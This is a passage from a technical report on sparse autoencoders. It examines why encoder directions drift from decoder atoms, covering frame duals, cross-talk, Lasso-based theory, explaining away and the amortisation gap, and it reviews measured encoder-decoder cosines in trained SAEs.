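### The true code and the Lasso solution

ALISTA's readouts are suited to recovering the true code behind a signal, which its training examples supply. This task is easy to confuse with minimising the Lasso objective, which needs no true codes. The two tasks have different answers because the ℓ₁ penalty shrinks the coefficients. For example, if the signal is a single atom at strength 1, the Lasso gives that atom a coefficient of 1 − λ.

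In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the Lasso objective itself, using two dictionaries of 256 atoms in 64 dimensions. One dictionary was random and the other consisted of images of handwritten digits. They report that ALISTA fails to converge with the digit dictionary.

They also proved that such a failure is unavoidable. If a layer of this kind leaves every Lasso solution unchanged, each readout must be a multiple of its corresponding atom, with the same multiple for all atoms. To see why, let the signal be dⱼ + v, where v is small and orthogonal to dⱼ. The Lasso solution gives atom j a coefficient of 1 − λ and every other atom zero, so the remainder x − Dz is λdⱼ + v. For the coefficient to stay at 1 − λ, readout j must give the same result for every such v, so it must be orthogonal to all of them and is therefore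 a multiple of dⱼ.

The three-atom dictionary gives a numerical example of the problem. With λ = 0.1, the signal (1, 0.01) has the Lasso solution (0.9, 0, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0.01). Reading the remainder with atom 1 gives 0.1, which a threshold of 0.1 exactly cancels, so the coefficient stays at 0.9. Reading it with ALISTA's readout (1, −0.35) gives only 0.0965, so the same threshold lowers the coefficient to 0.8965. This problem never arises in the first task, because the true code of a noiseless signal leaves no remainder.

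The loss of an SAE trained with an ℓ₁ penalty closely resembles the Lasso objective and doesn't use the true codes, so its training is closer to the second task. The theorem still doesn't justify tying the SAE's weights, because it only applies to layers that keep an existing Lasso solution fixed, and an SAE's single layer has to compute a code starting from zero. Ablin and colleagues trained a 40-layer LISTA on the Lasso objective and found that the readouts approached the atoms in the deep layers, which gives no reason to expect the same from a single layer.

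Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA*, trace part of ALISTA's failure to its update direction, Wᵀ(Dz − x), which doesn't line up with the gradient of the Lasso's squared error, Dᵀ(Dz − x). The update direction generally isn't the gradient of any function, because that would require WᵀD to be symmetric, and dividing each dual vector by its own leverage usually breaks the symmetry. In the three-atom dictionary, for example, readout 1's response to atom 2 is 0.59, but readout 2's response to atom 1 is 0.8.

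Their remedy is to require W = GᵀGD, with a square matrix G chosen so that cross-talk is small and each readout's response to its own atom is close to 1. WᵀD is then symmetric, and the update direction is the gradient of ½‖G(Dz − x)‖². This lets a network train without true codes, on an objective that measures the error after multiplying it by G. The network still won't reach the solution of the original Lasso, because Ablin and colleagues proved that this requires readouts proportional to the atoms.

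Requiring symmetry can also undo some of the reduction in cross-talk. In the three-atom dictionary, the only symmetric choice with exact unit responses is W = D, which brings the total squared cross-talk back from 1.69 to 2.00. Larger dictionaries usually leave more freedom, since G has many more entries than there are atoms. In the 2021 paper, with 500 random atoms in 250 dimensions, both kinds of readout had about the same cross-talk, with almost no loss of accuracy. But random atoms have nearly equal leverages, and when the leverages are equal the rescaled dual is already symmetric. Requiring symmetry could add more cross-talk in trained SAE dictionaries, whose leverages are less even.

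## What changes when only a few features are active at once?

The readouts so far minimise the average error over many inputs. On any one input, though, cross-talk comes only from the few active atoms. If few enough are active, a readout chosen for that input can cancel all the cross-talk.

### Exact readouts for a known support

Suppose we know the support A of an input, and its atoms are linearly independent. Let D_A be the matrix with those atoms as columns, and z_A the list of their coefficients. The least-squares estimate of z_A minimises ‖x − D_A z_A‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives D_AᵀD_A z_A = D_Aᵀx. Because the atoms are independent, D_AᵀD_A has an inverse, so

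z_A = W_Aᵀx, where W_A = D_A(D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹

The columns of W_A are the support-specific dual. Multiplying by the active atoms gives

W_AᵀD_A = (D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹D_AᵀD_A = I

so every readout has unit response to its own atom and no response to the other active atoms. Adding a vector orthogonal to all the active atoms would preserve this property, but it would lengthen the readout and let in more noise.

In the three-atom dictionary with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (0, 1), the exact readout for feature 1 depends on which other atom is active. It is (1, −1.33) with atom 2 and (1, 0) with atom 3. For example, the activation (1.8, 0.6) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 1.8d₁ + 0.6d₃. The correct reading for feature 1 is 1 if atom 2 is active, which the first readout gives, and 1.8 if atom 3 is active, which the second gives.

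In general, the support-specific readout for atom i is the part of dᵢ orthogonal to the other active atoms, scaled up so that its dot product with dᵢ is 1. Let f be the fraction of dᵢ's squared length that lies in the span of those other atoms. The cosine between the readout and dᵢ is then √(1 − f), and the readout has 1/(1 − f) times the noise variance of using dᵢ itself as the readout. When atom 2 is the only other active atom, atom 1 has f = 0.64, so the cosine is 0.6 and the noise variance is 2.8 times as large.

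The tilt is much smaller for random atoms in many dimensions. With 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions, f averages 39/768, or about 5%, which puts the readout about 13° from its atom. The median cosine in Nanda's replication was 0.5, which would require f = 0.75. Random overlap among active atoms can't explain a tilt that large on a typical support. Either features that fire together overlap heavily, or the readout is tilted for some reason other than reading active features exactly.

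### One readout for many supports

An SAE has only one readout for each feature. With 4,096 features and ten active at a time, each feature can appear in about 10²⁷ different supports. Costa and Tolooshams point out that different supports have different duals, so a shared encoder can only approximate them all.

In the three-atom dictionary, no single readout is exact for feature 1 both when feature 2 is also active and when feature 3 is. If the two cases are equally common and the other active feature is equally strong in both, the rescaled dual, (1, −0.35), is the best compromise among readouts with unit response to feature 1.

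### What a threshold adds

This compromise leaves errors when feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, cross-talk causes false readings, which a threshold can remove without changing the readout.

In the extreme case, no two features are ever active together, so each activation is zⱼdⱼ for a single feature j. Reading the active feature with its own atom is then exact, since dⱼᵀ(zⱼdⱼ) = zⱼ. The only errors are the false readings (dᵢᵀdⱼ)zⱼ on inactive features i, which are all the threshold needs to remove.

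When only one feature is active and its strength is positive, TopK with k = 1 always selects the correct atom. Two different unit vectors have an overlap below 1, so the active atom has the largest score. Tied weights therefore work perfectly in this case, however heavily the atoms overlap.

Reading each feature with its own atom and a fixed threshold doesn't always work. Suppose feature strengths in the three-atom dictionary range from 0.9 to 1. Reading feature 1 with its atom gives at least 0.9 when it is on and at most 0.8 when only feature 2 is on, so a threshold of 0.85 separates the two cases. If strengths range from 0.5 to 1, the reading can be as low as 0.5 when feature 1 is on and as high as 0.8 when only feature 2 is on, so no threshold works. The readout (1, −1.33) gives 0 for atom 2 and −1.33 for atom 3, so a threshold of zero separates the cases at every strength.

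So a tilt can help even between features that never fire together, as the LessWrong commenter suggested, but it helps detect the feature rather than measure its strength. It also can't do this for every feature. Since d₂ = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₃, any readout that gives 1 on atom 2 must give at least 0.71 on atom 1 or atom 3, so feature 2 needs a threshold above zero whichever readout is used.

When a ReLU's bias sets the threshold, the bias also lowers the readings of active features. A bias of −0.85 turns strengths of 0.9 and 1 into 0.05 and 0.15, and no single rescaling restores both. JumpReLU, another common nonlinearity, avoids this problem by setting readings below a threshold to zero and leaving higher readings unchanged.

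If the threshold rejects all false readings, only inputs with feature i on still matter. The weight for cross-talk from feature j then changes from E[zⱼ²] to E[zⱼ² | i on], the average of zⱼ² over those inputs. The two weights are equal if the features fire independently, so the best direction doesn't change, and the new weight is zero if they never fire together. Most features fall between these two cases. In the earlier example with weights of 0.2 and 0.02, the best readout for measuring feature 1 changes from (1, −1.04) to the atom itself if feature 2 never fires with feature 1. Mutual exclusion had almost no effect on the least-error linear readout, but it can remove the tilt completely when there is a threshold.

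### A balance for every active feature

Costa and Tolooshams use an identity to show where cross-talk can go in a trained SAE. Take an input on which feature i is active, and assume the nonlinearity passes its score through with slope one, so that zᵢ = wᵢᵀx + bᵢ. Here z is the SAE's own code, not a true code behind the data. The activation is the reconstruction plus a residual r, so x = Dz + r. Substituting this into the score and moving zᵢ to the other side gives

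0 = (wᵢᵀdᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢᵀdⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ + wᵢᵀr

The four terms are the departure from unit response, the incoming cross-talk, the bias, and the readout's response to the SAE's reconstruction error. They must sum to zero on every such input, and also on average over the inputs where the feature is on.

The identity also holds for SAEs that reconstruct poorly. Suppose a tied encoder without bias is applied to d₁ + d₂ = (1.8, 0.6) in the three-atom dictionary, with only atoms 1 and 2 selected. Both readings are 1.8, so the reconstruction is 1.8 times the input and the residual is −0.8 times the input. For feature 1, the cross-talk is 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. It cancels with the response to the residual, which is −1.44 only because the reconstruction is wrong.

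To rule this out, Costa and Tolooshams assume that the codes are close to the least-squares codes for the chosen support. The gradient condition is then D_Aᵀr = 0, so the residual r is orthogonal to every active atom. If each readout is tied to its feature's direction, the last term disappears and something else has to compensate for the cross-talk, but the term can remain if they are untied, because a readout may then point partly outside the span of the active atoms.

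The analysis also holds the support fixed, so it applies to ReLU and JumpReLU while the same features stay on, and to TopK while the same features stay selected. It doesn't explain how the encoder chooses the support. The least-squares condition doesn't establish whether that choice is right either, because an SAE could assign the best possible strengths to the wrong atoms and still satisfy D_Aᵀr = 0. In the trained SAEs, the condition holds only approximately.

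### Four ways to absorb cross-talk

For a tied encoder with unit-length readouts and no bias, the identity reduces to (D_AᵀD_A − I)z_A = 0. A single input with several active features can satisfy this if positive and negative cross-talk cancel. But if the codes that occur on support A span all |A| dimensions, then D_AᵀD_A = I, so the atoms in A must be orthogonal.

Costa and Tolooshams also show how training pushes towards this. For two active features with overlap g, one small gradient step of size η, followed by rescaling the atoms to unit length, changes the overlap to approximately

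g(1 − 2η‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²)

In the example with both readings at 1.8, a step of 0.01 lowers the overlap from 0.8 to about 0.78. This part of the training signal comes only from inputs where both features are on, so it acts most often on pairs that frequently fire together. The result covers a single input with two active features and doesn't prove that a whole dictionary converges. The features in an overcomplete dictionary also can't all be orthogonal to each other.

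**Bias.** With tied, unit-length readouts, the bias that balances the average cross-talk is

bᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢᵀdⱼ) E[zⱼ | i on]

The bias given by the formula can conflict with the bias that a ReLU needs as a threshold. For features that never fire together, the formula gives zero, but the ReLU may need a large negative bias to reject false readings.

**Encoder length.** With tied directions and no bias, the length αᵢ that balances the average is

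αᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢᵀdⱼ) E[zⱼ | i on] / E[zᵢ | i on])

Changing the length can also weaken the push towards orthogonality. In a tied SAE whose atoms can shrink along with the readouts, a gradient step is guaranteed not to increase a positive overlap g between two atoms only if their squared lengths sum to more than 2/(1 + g). When two atoms of equal length reach exactly that sum, they reconstruct an equal mixture of their features perfectly, so no error remains to push them apart.

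If the encoder direction is untied from its atom, we can choose it to target a response of 1 to that atom and 0 to the atoms that are often active with it, so the atom can still overlap with those others.

Suppose feature 1 in the three-atom dictionary always has strength 1 when it is on, and feature 2 is also on in half of those cases, again at strength 1. The formulas give a bias of −0.4 or a length of 0.71. The table compares these with the atom and with the exact readout for atoms 1 and 2. The last column shows the results when feature 3 is on with feature 1 instead, a case not in the data used to set the bias and length. The correct value is 1 in every case.

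| Encoder for feature 1 | Feature 1 alone | With feature 2 | With feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom, no bias | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Atom, bias −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Atom, length 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 0.71 |
| Direction (1, −1.33) | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |

Adjusting either the bias or the length corrects the average reading over the first two columns, but leaves both individual readings wrong. Adjusting the length does better because it also shrinks the difference between the two readings. Changing the direction corrects both readings, but it fails on the support it wasn't chosen for. A ReLU would turn the −0.33 reading into zero, so the SAE would miss feature 1.

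A trained SAE can combine all four, so a small tilt doesn't mean there is little cross-talk to absorb. The atoms may have become orthogonal, or the bias and length may be compensating.

### Explaining away

According to Proposition 4.1 of Vafaii and colleagues, introduced at the start of this report, a better nonlinearity cannot fully make up for having only one readout per feature. If a feature's atom partly overlaps another, no function of a single score gives the exact probability that the feature is on. The reason is explaining away, in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely.

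In their illustration, a lawn is wet, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. The roof is also wet, which is evidence of rain. The sprinkler doesn't reach the roof, but the wet roof still makes it less likely that the sprinkler ran, because rain would explain the wet lawn.

In their numerical version, an observation has two coordinates, lawn wetness and roof wetness. Rain adds (2, 3) and the sprinkler adds (2, 0). Each occurs independently with probability 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05 in each coordinate. Suppose the lawn reading is 2 and the roof reading is 1.5, which is halfway between the roof values expected with and without rain. The probability that the sprinkler was on is then 0.29. Raising the roof reading to 3 while keeping the lawn reading at 2 lowers that probability to 0.03.

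A readout for the sprinkler should therefore subtract something for a wet roof. How much depends on the observation. For two features with equal noise in every direction, the log-odds that feature 1 is on increase fastest in the direction

d₁ − h(x)d₂

where h(x) is the probability that feature 2 is on if feature 1 is off, minus the same probability if feature 1 is on, both given x. In other words, h(x) is how much feature 1 would explain away feature 2. The table gives its value for the sprinkler at four observations, along with the angle between this direction and the sprinkler's own atom.

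| Lawn, roof | Probability of sprinkler | h(x) | Tilt away from the atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0° |
| 2, 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 44° |
| 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 52° |
| 4, 3 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 2° |

When everything is dry, rain is very unlikely whether or not the sprinkler ran. At (4, 3), rain is almost certain either way. In both cases there is nothing to explain away, so the best direction is almost the atom. The tilt is large when knowing whether the sprinkler ran would change our estimate of whether it had rained.

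With two features, if the probability depended only on wᵀx + b, moving x at right angles to w would never change it, so the log-odds would always increase fastest along w or −w. But they increase fastest along d₁ − h(x)d₂, which changes direction as h(x) changes, so the probability can't depend only on wᵀx + b. The exceptions are orthogonal atoms, for which h(x) is always zero, and parallel atoms, for which changing h(x) doesn't turn the direction. In an overcomplete dictionary with no parallel atoms, at most m − 1 atoms can be exceptions, and almost every dictionary has none.

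Vafaii and colleagues also numerically fitted the best single-readout encoder for this example, allowing any function of the score. The sprinkler's readout was 20° from its atom, on the side away from rain, which is a compromise between the directions in the table. The resulting probabilities were 0.14 and 0.06, where the exact values are 0.29 and 0.03. So the best one-pass readout can still tilt away from the feature's atom even when the nonlinearity is unrestricted.

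The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but not TopK SAEs, because whether a TopK feature fires depends on all the other scores. It requires the probability to be exact even for very rare inputs. It doesn't give the size of the error in a trained SAE.

### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a related limit for feature strengths in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best sparse codes an SAE's encoder can produce and the optimal codes an unrestricted search could find. They prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have a gap when the codes have at most k nonzero entries, with k at least 2, even if there are enough dimensions for a search to recover every code. They argue that the scores before the nonlinearity vary in at most m dimensions,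 which isn't enough to put all the codes back in their correct positions.

Suppose some function of wᵢᵀx gives the exact strength zᵢ of feature i on every input with two active features. When feature j is also active, changing zⱼ alone must leave the output the same. If the cross-talk wᵢᵀdⱼ isn't zero, changing zⱼ moves the score wᵢᵀx through a range of values, and the output must be constant over that range. But a slightly different zᵢ produces an overlapping range and requires a different output, which is a contradiction. The cross-talk from every other atom must therefore be exactly zero. This is possible only for an atom with a leverage of 1, so an overcomplete dictionary always has some features that no single readout can measure exactly.

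TopK doesn't avoid this limit, because it outputs the selected scores unchanged. The limit holds only when k is at least 2, since a tied TopK encoder has no gap when only one feature is active at a time.

O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and gave every method the true dictionary. An encoder with an extra hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true codes was nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder's. Optimising the code separately for each input, starting from the SAE's code, did best. The SAE's encoder weights were already free to differ from the atoms, so untying the two was not enough to close the gap. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that, with a learned dictionary, replacing the encoder with iterative inference did not close the gap in feature recovery.

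Imperfect training can also cause a gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation. The theorems concern only expressiveness, so they don't explain a readout whose direction is poor because of training.

One remedy is to let active features change each other's scores. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an encoder that starts from a code of zero and repeats the update

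z ← AbsTopK(Vz + Wᵀ(x − b))

five times, where AbsTopK keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value and V is a learned matrix. This is learned ISTA with a different nonlinearity. After the first step, V can lower a feature's score when another active feature already accounts for the evidence. Ordinary ISTA can reach an optimal Lasso code this way using the atoms themselves as readouts. How far the best readout tilts from its atom therefore depends on how many steps the encoder has, as well as on the dictionary and the data.

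## Do trained sparse autoencoders learn such readouts?

Training an SAE doesn't directly minimise interference, so we have to measure whether its encoder ends up near the best readouts. A toy model is the easiest place to start, because we know the true features and can calculate the best readout for each one.

### Toy models with known features

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes several small SAEs trained on artificial activations. In the first run, four features have orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, all independently and at strength 1. After training on 100 million activations, an SAE with four latents recovered all four features, and its encoder and decoder directions both matched the true ones.

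This agrees with the theory but hardly tests it. Orthogonal atoms don't interfere, so each atom equals both its canonical dual and its support-specific dual, and an encoder that matches the atom also matches both duals.

Two later runs put ten features into nine dimensions, with the directions adjusted to be as close to orthogonal as possible. Ten unit vectors spread this evenly form a tight frame with overlaps of ±1/9, and the post reports overlaps of about ±10%. With equal weights, every atom is its own best readout, with an unavoidable interference of 1/9. Weighting by the actual firing rates, which are again 25% for feature 0 and 5% for the others, makes the frame operator 0.056 times the identity plus 0.2 times d₀d₀ᵀ. Atom 0 is still an eigenvector, and the best readouts for the other nine features tilt by only about 5°.

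If interference were the only influence, an untied SAE should show almost no drift here. Neither run isolates interference, because in both of them feature 1 fires only when feature 0 does. In the untied SAE, the encoder for feature 0 learned to switch off whenever feature 1 was on. This moved it far from feature 0's atom, even though feature 0 is the one feature whose best readout shouldn't move at all. The cause is absorption, a fault in which another SAE feature accounts for part of feature 0's activity. The same thing happened with the four orthogonal features once feature 1 depended on feature 0, even though those true features do not interfere.

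The researchers also noticed that the encoder for feature 0 had unusually little cross-talk from features 2 to 9. The cross-talk was concentrated in feature 1 instead. The squared responses to the other nine atoms must add up to at least 1/9, the interference floor, and in this tight frame a readout that responds to feature 0 with 1 and to eight of the other atoms with 0 must respond to the ninth with 1 or −1. A response of −1 to feature 1 cancels the response to feature 0 when both features are on.

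The tied SAE recovered all ten directions, with some reconstruction error. Since the frame is tight, a different linear readout would have done almost no better than the tied one.

In the comments, one of the researchers asked whether anyone knew of a firing pattern for which untied weights find better features than tied ones. Nobody had an example, and one commenter suspected that toy models like this are often too symmetrical for untied weights to be useful. Frame theory supports that suspicion, since symmetrical arrangements tend to be tight. A more informative toy model would have features that fire independently but whose directions overlap unevenly. The three-atom dictionary would work, since its best readouts under equal weights tilt 19°, 0° and 16° from the features' own directions. If a trained encoder reproduced all three angles, it would be hard to explain them by anything other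 than interference.

### The first measured cosines

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used tied weights, so each feature's encoder direction had to match its decoder direction. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published SAEs with untied weights and gave the three base64 features as an example of encoder directions spreading apart to avoid cross-talk.

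The median cosine of 0.5 comes from Nanda's (2023) *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He trained an SAE with 16,384 atoms on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. A cosine of 0.5 means a typical encoder direction is 60° from its decoder direction. The distribution peaks mainly near 0.5 and seems to have a second peak near 0.75, which he could not explain.

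The median leaves out about 60% of the features, which fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, while their decoder directions varied widely. Including them would have mixed two very different groups, but leaving them out means that the median of 0.5 describes only about 6,500 features. Nanda also reports a bug that let the decoder vectors drift from length one. Cosines don't depend on length, so the bug doesn't distort the measurement, though it may have affected the training.

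He explained the gap by distinguishing a "representation" direction, which a feature adds to the activation, from a "detection" direction, which recovers its coefficient. He thought the two should coincide only if all the representation directions are orthogonal, which superposition rules out. But they also coincide in tight frames, so the size of the gap depends on how unevenly the atoms overlap.

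### How much drift would random atoms produce?

A dictionary of random directions gives a useful baseline for that unevenness. Suppose the weights are equal and there is no noise. Let T be the frame operator of all the atoms except dᵢ. The best readout, S⁻¹dᵢ up to length, is parallel to T⁻¹dᵢ, because adding dᵢdᵢᵀ to T changes only the length of the result. A random atom has no preferred direction relative to the others. In a large dictionary, its cosine with T⁻¹dᵢ is therefore close to the mean of 1/λ divided by the root mean square of 1/λ, where λ runs over the eigenvalues of T. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices of this kind, then gives

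cosine ≈ √(1 − m/p)

For eight atoms per dimension, as in Nanda's SAE, the formula gives a cosine of 0.94, or a tilt of 21°. If we count only the 6,500 frequent features, there are 3.2 atoms per dimension and the cosine is 0.83. Both cosines are well above 0.5. The formula also implies that drift from random overlaps shrinks as a dictionary gets wider, because the overlaps balance better.

Trained atoms are not random, however. A commenter on Nanda's post calculated the cosines between different frequent atoms and found a variance of about 0.002, four times the value for random directions. We can use this to estimate how uneven the frame operator's eigenvalues are, since the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared overlaps, including each atom's overlap with itself. For the frequent atoms, the mean squared eigenvalue is about 4.4 times the square of the mean eigenvalue. The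 ratio would be 1.3 for random atoms and 1 for a tight frame.

If the smallest and largest eigenvalues are α and β, that ratio can't exceed (α + β)²/(4αβ). This bound is one over the square of Kantorovich's lower limit on the cosine, so the limit must be 1/√4.4 ≈ 0.48 or lower. The geometry of the frequent atoms therefore seems to allow a cosine of 0.5 even with equal weights, although the margin is small and the variance is a rounded figure. The limit concerns the worst-placed direction, so it doesn't imply that a typical atom should have a cosine that low. Finding the expected median would require computing the dual.

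### What the encoder's length shows

Another comment on the same post is about the dot product between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. In a run that Bricken and colleagues plotted, the dot products clustered tightly near 1 for frequent features and spread widely around 0 for very rare ones. The commenter found nearly the same distribution in Nanda's SAE. When decoder vectors have length 1, this dot product is the readout's response to its own atom, so that response is close to 1 for frequent features.

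That rules out the canonical dual as a description of these encoders, since its responses would average only 1/8 with eight atoms per dimension. The rescaled dual and the atom itself both give the right responses. To reconstruct a feature that fires alone, an SAE needs a response near 1, whatever direction its encoder reads along. The dot products are therefore consistent with a least-interference readout, but also with other readouts.

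A readout with unit response and a cosine of 0.5 with its atom must be twice as long as the atom. If the noise is equal in every direction, this gives the readout four times the noise variance it would have if it matched the atom. An encoder optimized only to estimate its feature accurately would have this much noise only if the readout avoided larger errors from other features.

### A second measurement, from text embeddings

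O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap in SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, where a single vector represents each abstract. In an SAE trained on computer science abstracts, with 9,216 atoms in 1,536 dimensions and 64 active features, the mean cosine was 0.57, or about 55°. The baseline for random atoms, with the same six atoms per dimension, would be 0.91.

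The encoder directions started out parallel to the decoder directions, so the gap between them developed during training. Interference may not be the only cause, though. The collection had about 153,000 abstracts, and 13,200 training steps with batches of 1,024 would have gone through it nearly 90 times. With that much repetition, an encoder with 14 million weights might also have fit chance patterns in these particular abstracts.

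O'Neill and colleagues also compared each feature's cosine with how much its atom overlaps its nearest neighbour. They found a slight negative correlation, so features with close neighbours tended to drift somewhat more. They suggest, reasonably, that such features need a more distinctive detection direction to avoid interference. But the nearest neighbour is a poor predictor of the best readout. In the three-atom dictionary, the atom with the most total overlap is the only one that doesn't tilt. So we might expect only a weak correlation even if encoders did follow the dual. The same correlation could also appear if they didn't, for example if related features overlap and are also subject to absorption.

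The cosine between each atom and its computed dual is the better predictor. If interference caused the drift, features with a low predicted cosine should also have a low measured one. The correlation with the nearest neighbour is a rough substitute for that comparison, and the average of 0.57 is even weaker evidence about the cause.

### Giving the encoder more freedom

In a more controlled experiment, Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on the activations after layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The types were TopK; JumpReLU; BatchTopK, which selects the largest scores across a whole batch of inputs; and Matryoshka, which trains several nested dictionaries together. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions and a target of 40 active features, and was trained on 200 million tokens. They initialized each encoder to equal its decoder and kept the decoder vectors at length one throughout training.

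For each type, they began with a tied encoder without a bias and then relaxed each constraint separately. The table shows the percentage of variance in new data that each SAE did not reconstruct.

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no bias | 11.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Tied, with bias | 8.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Tied, free length | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
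| Tied, free length and bias | 8.5 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Untied, no bias | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

Untied weights give the lowest error, or tie for it, in every column, but a tied encoder with a bias and an adjustable length comes within 0.2 percentage points. So most of the benefit of a more flexible encoder is available without any drift. A commenter on the absorption post had called untied weights a hack that SAEs need for sparsity on real problems. In these experiments, the number of active features was nearly the same in every row of a column, so the tied encoder was about as sparse as the untied one.

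The comparison may understate the value of a free direction. The untied encoders had no bias, and adding one might have helped them. About 5% of features were dead in the untied BatchTopK SAE, 6% in Matryoshka and 18% in JumpReLU, compared with less than 1% in every tied version, so the untied SAEs matched or beat the tied ones with fewer working features. Reconstruction error also doesn't measure whether two SAEs chose the same features for an input, which matters more for interpretation.

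### Do the bias and length match their predictions?

The balance between cross-talk, bias, length and reconstruction error predicts the bias of a tied encoder from its atoms and codes. Costa and Tolooshams found that the learned biases in the tied SAEs with a bias closely matched these predictions, differing on average by 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK and by 0.11 to 0.14 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU. The predicted lengths were about as accurate in the SAEs with free lengths, with discrepancies of 0.03 to 0.06 for TopK and BatchTopK and 0.11 to 0.15 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU.

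This agreement is limited evidence for the theory, because the predictions come from an identity that every active feature must satisfy. For the bias, the difference between the predicted and learned values equals the readout's average response to the SAE's reconstruction error, so the prediction can fail only if that response is large. The results therefore show that the codes are close to the least-squares codes for their supports, especially in TopK and BatchTopK. This supports an assumption of the theory, but a tied encoder has to use the decoder's directions, so the results don't test whether an untied encoder would learn directions closer to the duals.

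### What happens to features that fire together

In the tied SAEs without a bias, pairs of features that often fired together strongly, as measured by the average product of their codes, mostly had nearly orthogonal atoms, and some had atoms that overlapped negatively. During training, the total squared overlap of all pairs rose, so the dictionary as a whole became less orthogonal. The interference weighted by how features fire together still fell from its peak.

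Costa and Tolooshams repeated those training runs with three random seeds and found a stable overall pattern, although the dictionaries differed. When they matched each atom to the most similar atom from another seed, the average cosine was only 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the type of SAE. The pressure towards orthogonality therefore doesn't seem to depend on learning one particular set of features.

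In the untied SAEs, pairs with strong co-firing tended to have positive overlap, while their encoder cross-talk stayed near zero. The overlap alone is consistent with the dual prediction but does not confirm it, because the tied SAEs with a bias or a free length showed a similar tendency.

The cross-talk measurement tests the dual prediction, because an encoder that pointed along its own atom would have had positive cross-talk wherever the atoms overlapped positively. The near-zero result shows that free encoders turn away from atoms that are often active at the same time.

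This evidence doesn't show how close trained encoders get to any particular dual. The rescaled dual, the firing-rate-weighted dual and the support-specific dual would all tend to reduce this cross-talk, but they differ in how much would remain and how far each encoder would tilt. Costa and Tolooshams concentrate on pairs of features and don't report the cosine between an encoder direction and its own atom, so we can't compare their SAEs with the values of 0.5 and 0.57.

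Even if cross-talk is "near zero" for each pair, readings on a full support can be inaccurate. In a dictionary of this shape, the root-mean-square cross-talk over all pairs can't fall below 0.035 for readouts with unit response, and each reading collects cross-talk from 39 other active features. If all of them had strength 1 and cross-talk of 0.035 with random signs, the typical error would be about 0.22. If the signs agreed, the error would be 1.4, more than the feature's own contribution. The paper similarly notes that the pattern fits approximate duality, but that the distributions for pairs do not establish exact duality on every support.

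### Overlap that remains in the reconstruction

If encoders can avoid cross-talk, decoder vectors can overlap, and in the untied SAEs they overlapped a lot. Costa and Tolooshams split the average squared length of the reconstruction into a part from each feature alone and a part from each pair. Pair contributions can be positive or negative. In the untied SAEs, their absolute values summed to roughly 40–50% of the total, while their net contribution was about 15–25%. This suggests that positive pairs added around a third of the total and negative pairs subtracted around an eighth.

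The untied SAEs had the largest positive contribution in all four types. In the tied SAEs without a bias, positive and negative contributions largely cancelled, so a small net contribution did not mean that the features had stopped overlapping. These contributions describe how the decoder reconstructs an activation. They are consistent with the idea that an untied encoder can read overlapping atoms, but large contributions could also occur with poor readouts. Costa and Tolooshams warn that a positive contribution doesn't imply good reconstruction or interpretable features.

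SAEs with 1,000 atoms trained on images of handwritten digits again had the least interference in the most constrained setting. Publicly released SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B also had substantial interference, generally more than the untied SAEs in the main experiment. The released SAEs were trained for longer and with a different recipe, which may account for some of the difference.

These further checks concern overlap and interference in the decoder. The evidence about encoder cross-talk comes from one layer of one language model, with one seed for each type of SAE. All four types agree, which is encouraging, but they share the same activations and most of the training procedure.

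Nanda, O'Neill and colleagues, and Costa and Tolooshams do not compare their encoders with a computed dual. The dual takes little computation. For the Pythia SAEs, it requires inverting the weighted frame operator, a 768 × 768 matrix that can be built from the decoder and a sample of codes. With random atoms and equal weights, the best readouts for a dictionary of this shape would be only about 12° from their atoms. The real atoms and firing rates would give a different angle for each feature. If interference explains most of the drift, the trained encoder should lie closer to the computed dual than to the atom.

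## When does a gap between encoder and decoder point to a fault?

If a trained encoder lay close to the computed dual, it would read its own decoder's atoms well, but those atoms might still not match the features in the language model. In feature absorption, the fault that made one encoder in the toy models switch off, the encoder fits the decoder but the decoder is wrong.

### Absorption between orthogonal features

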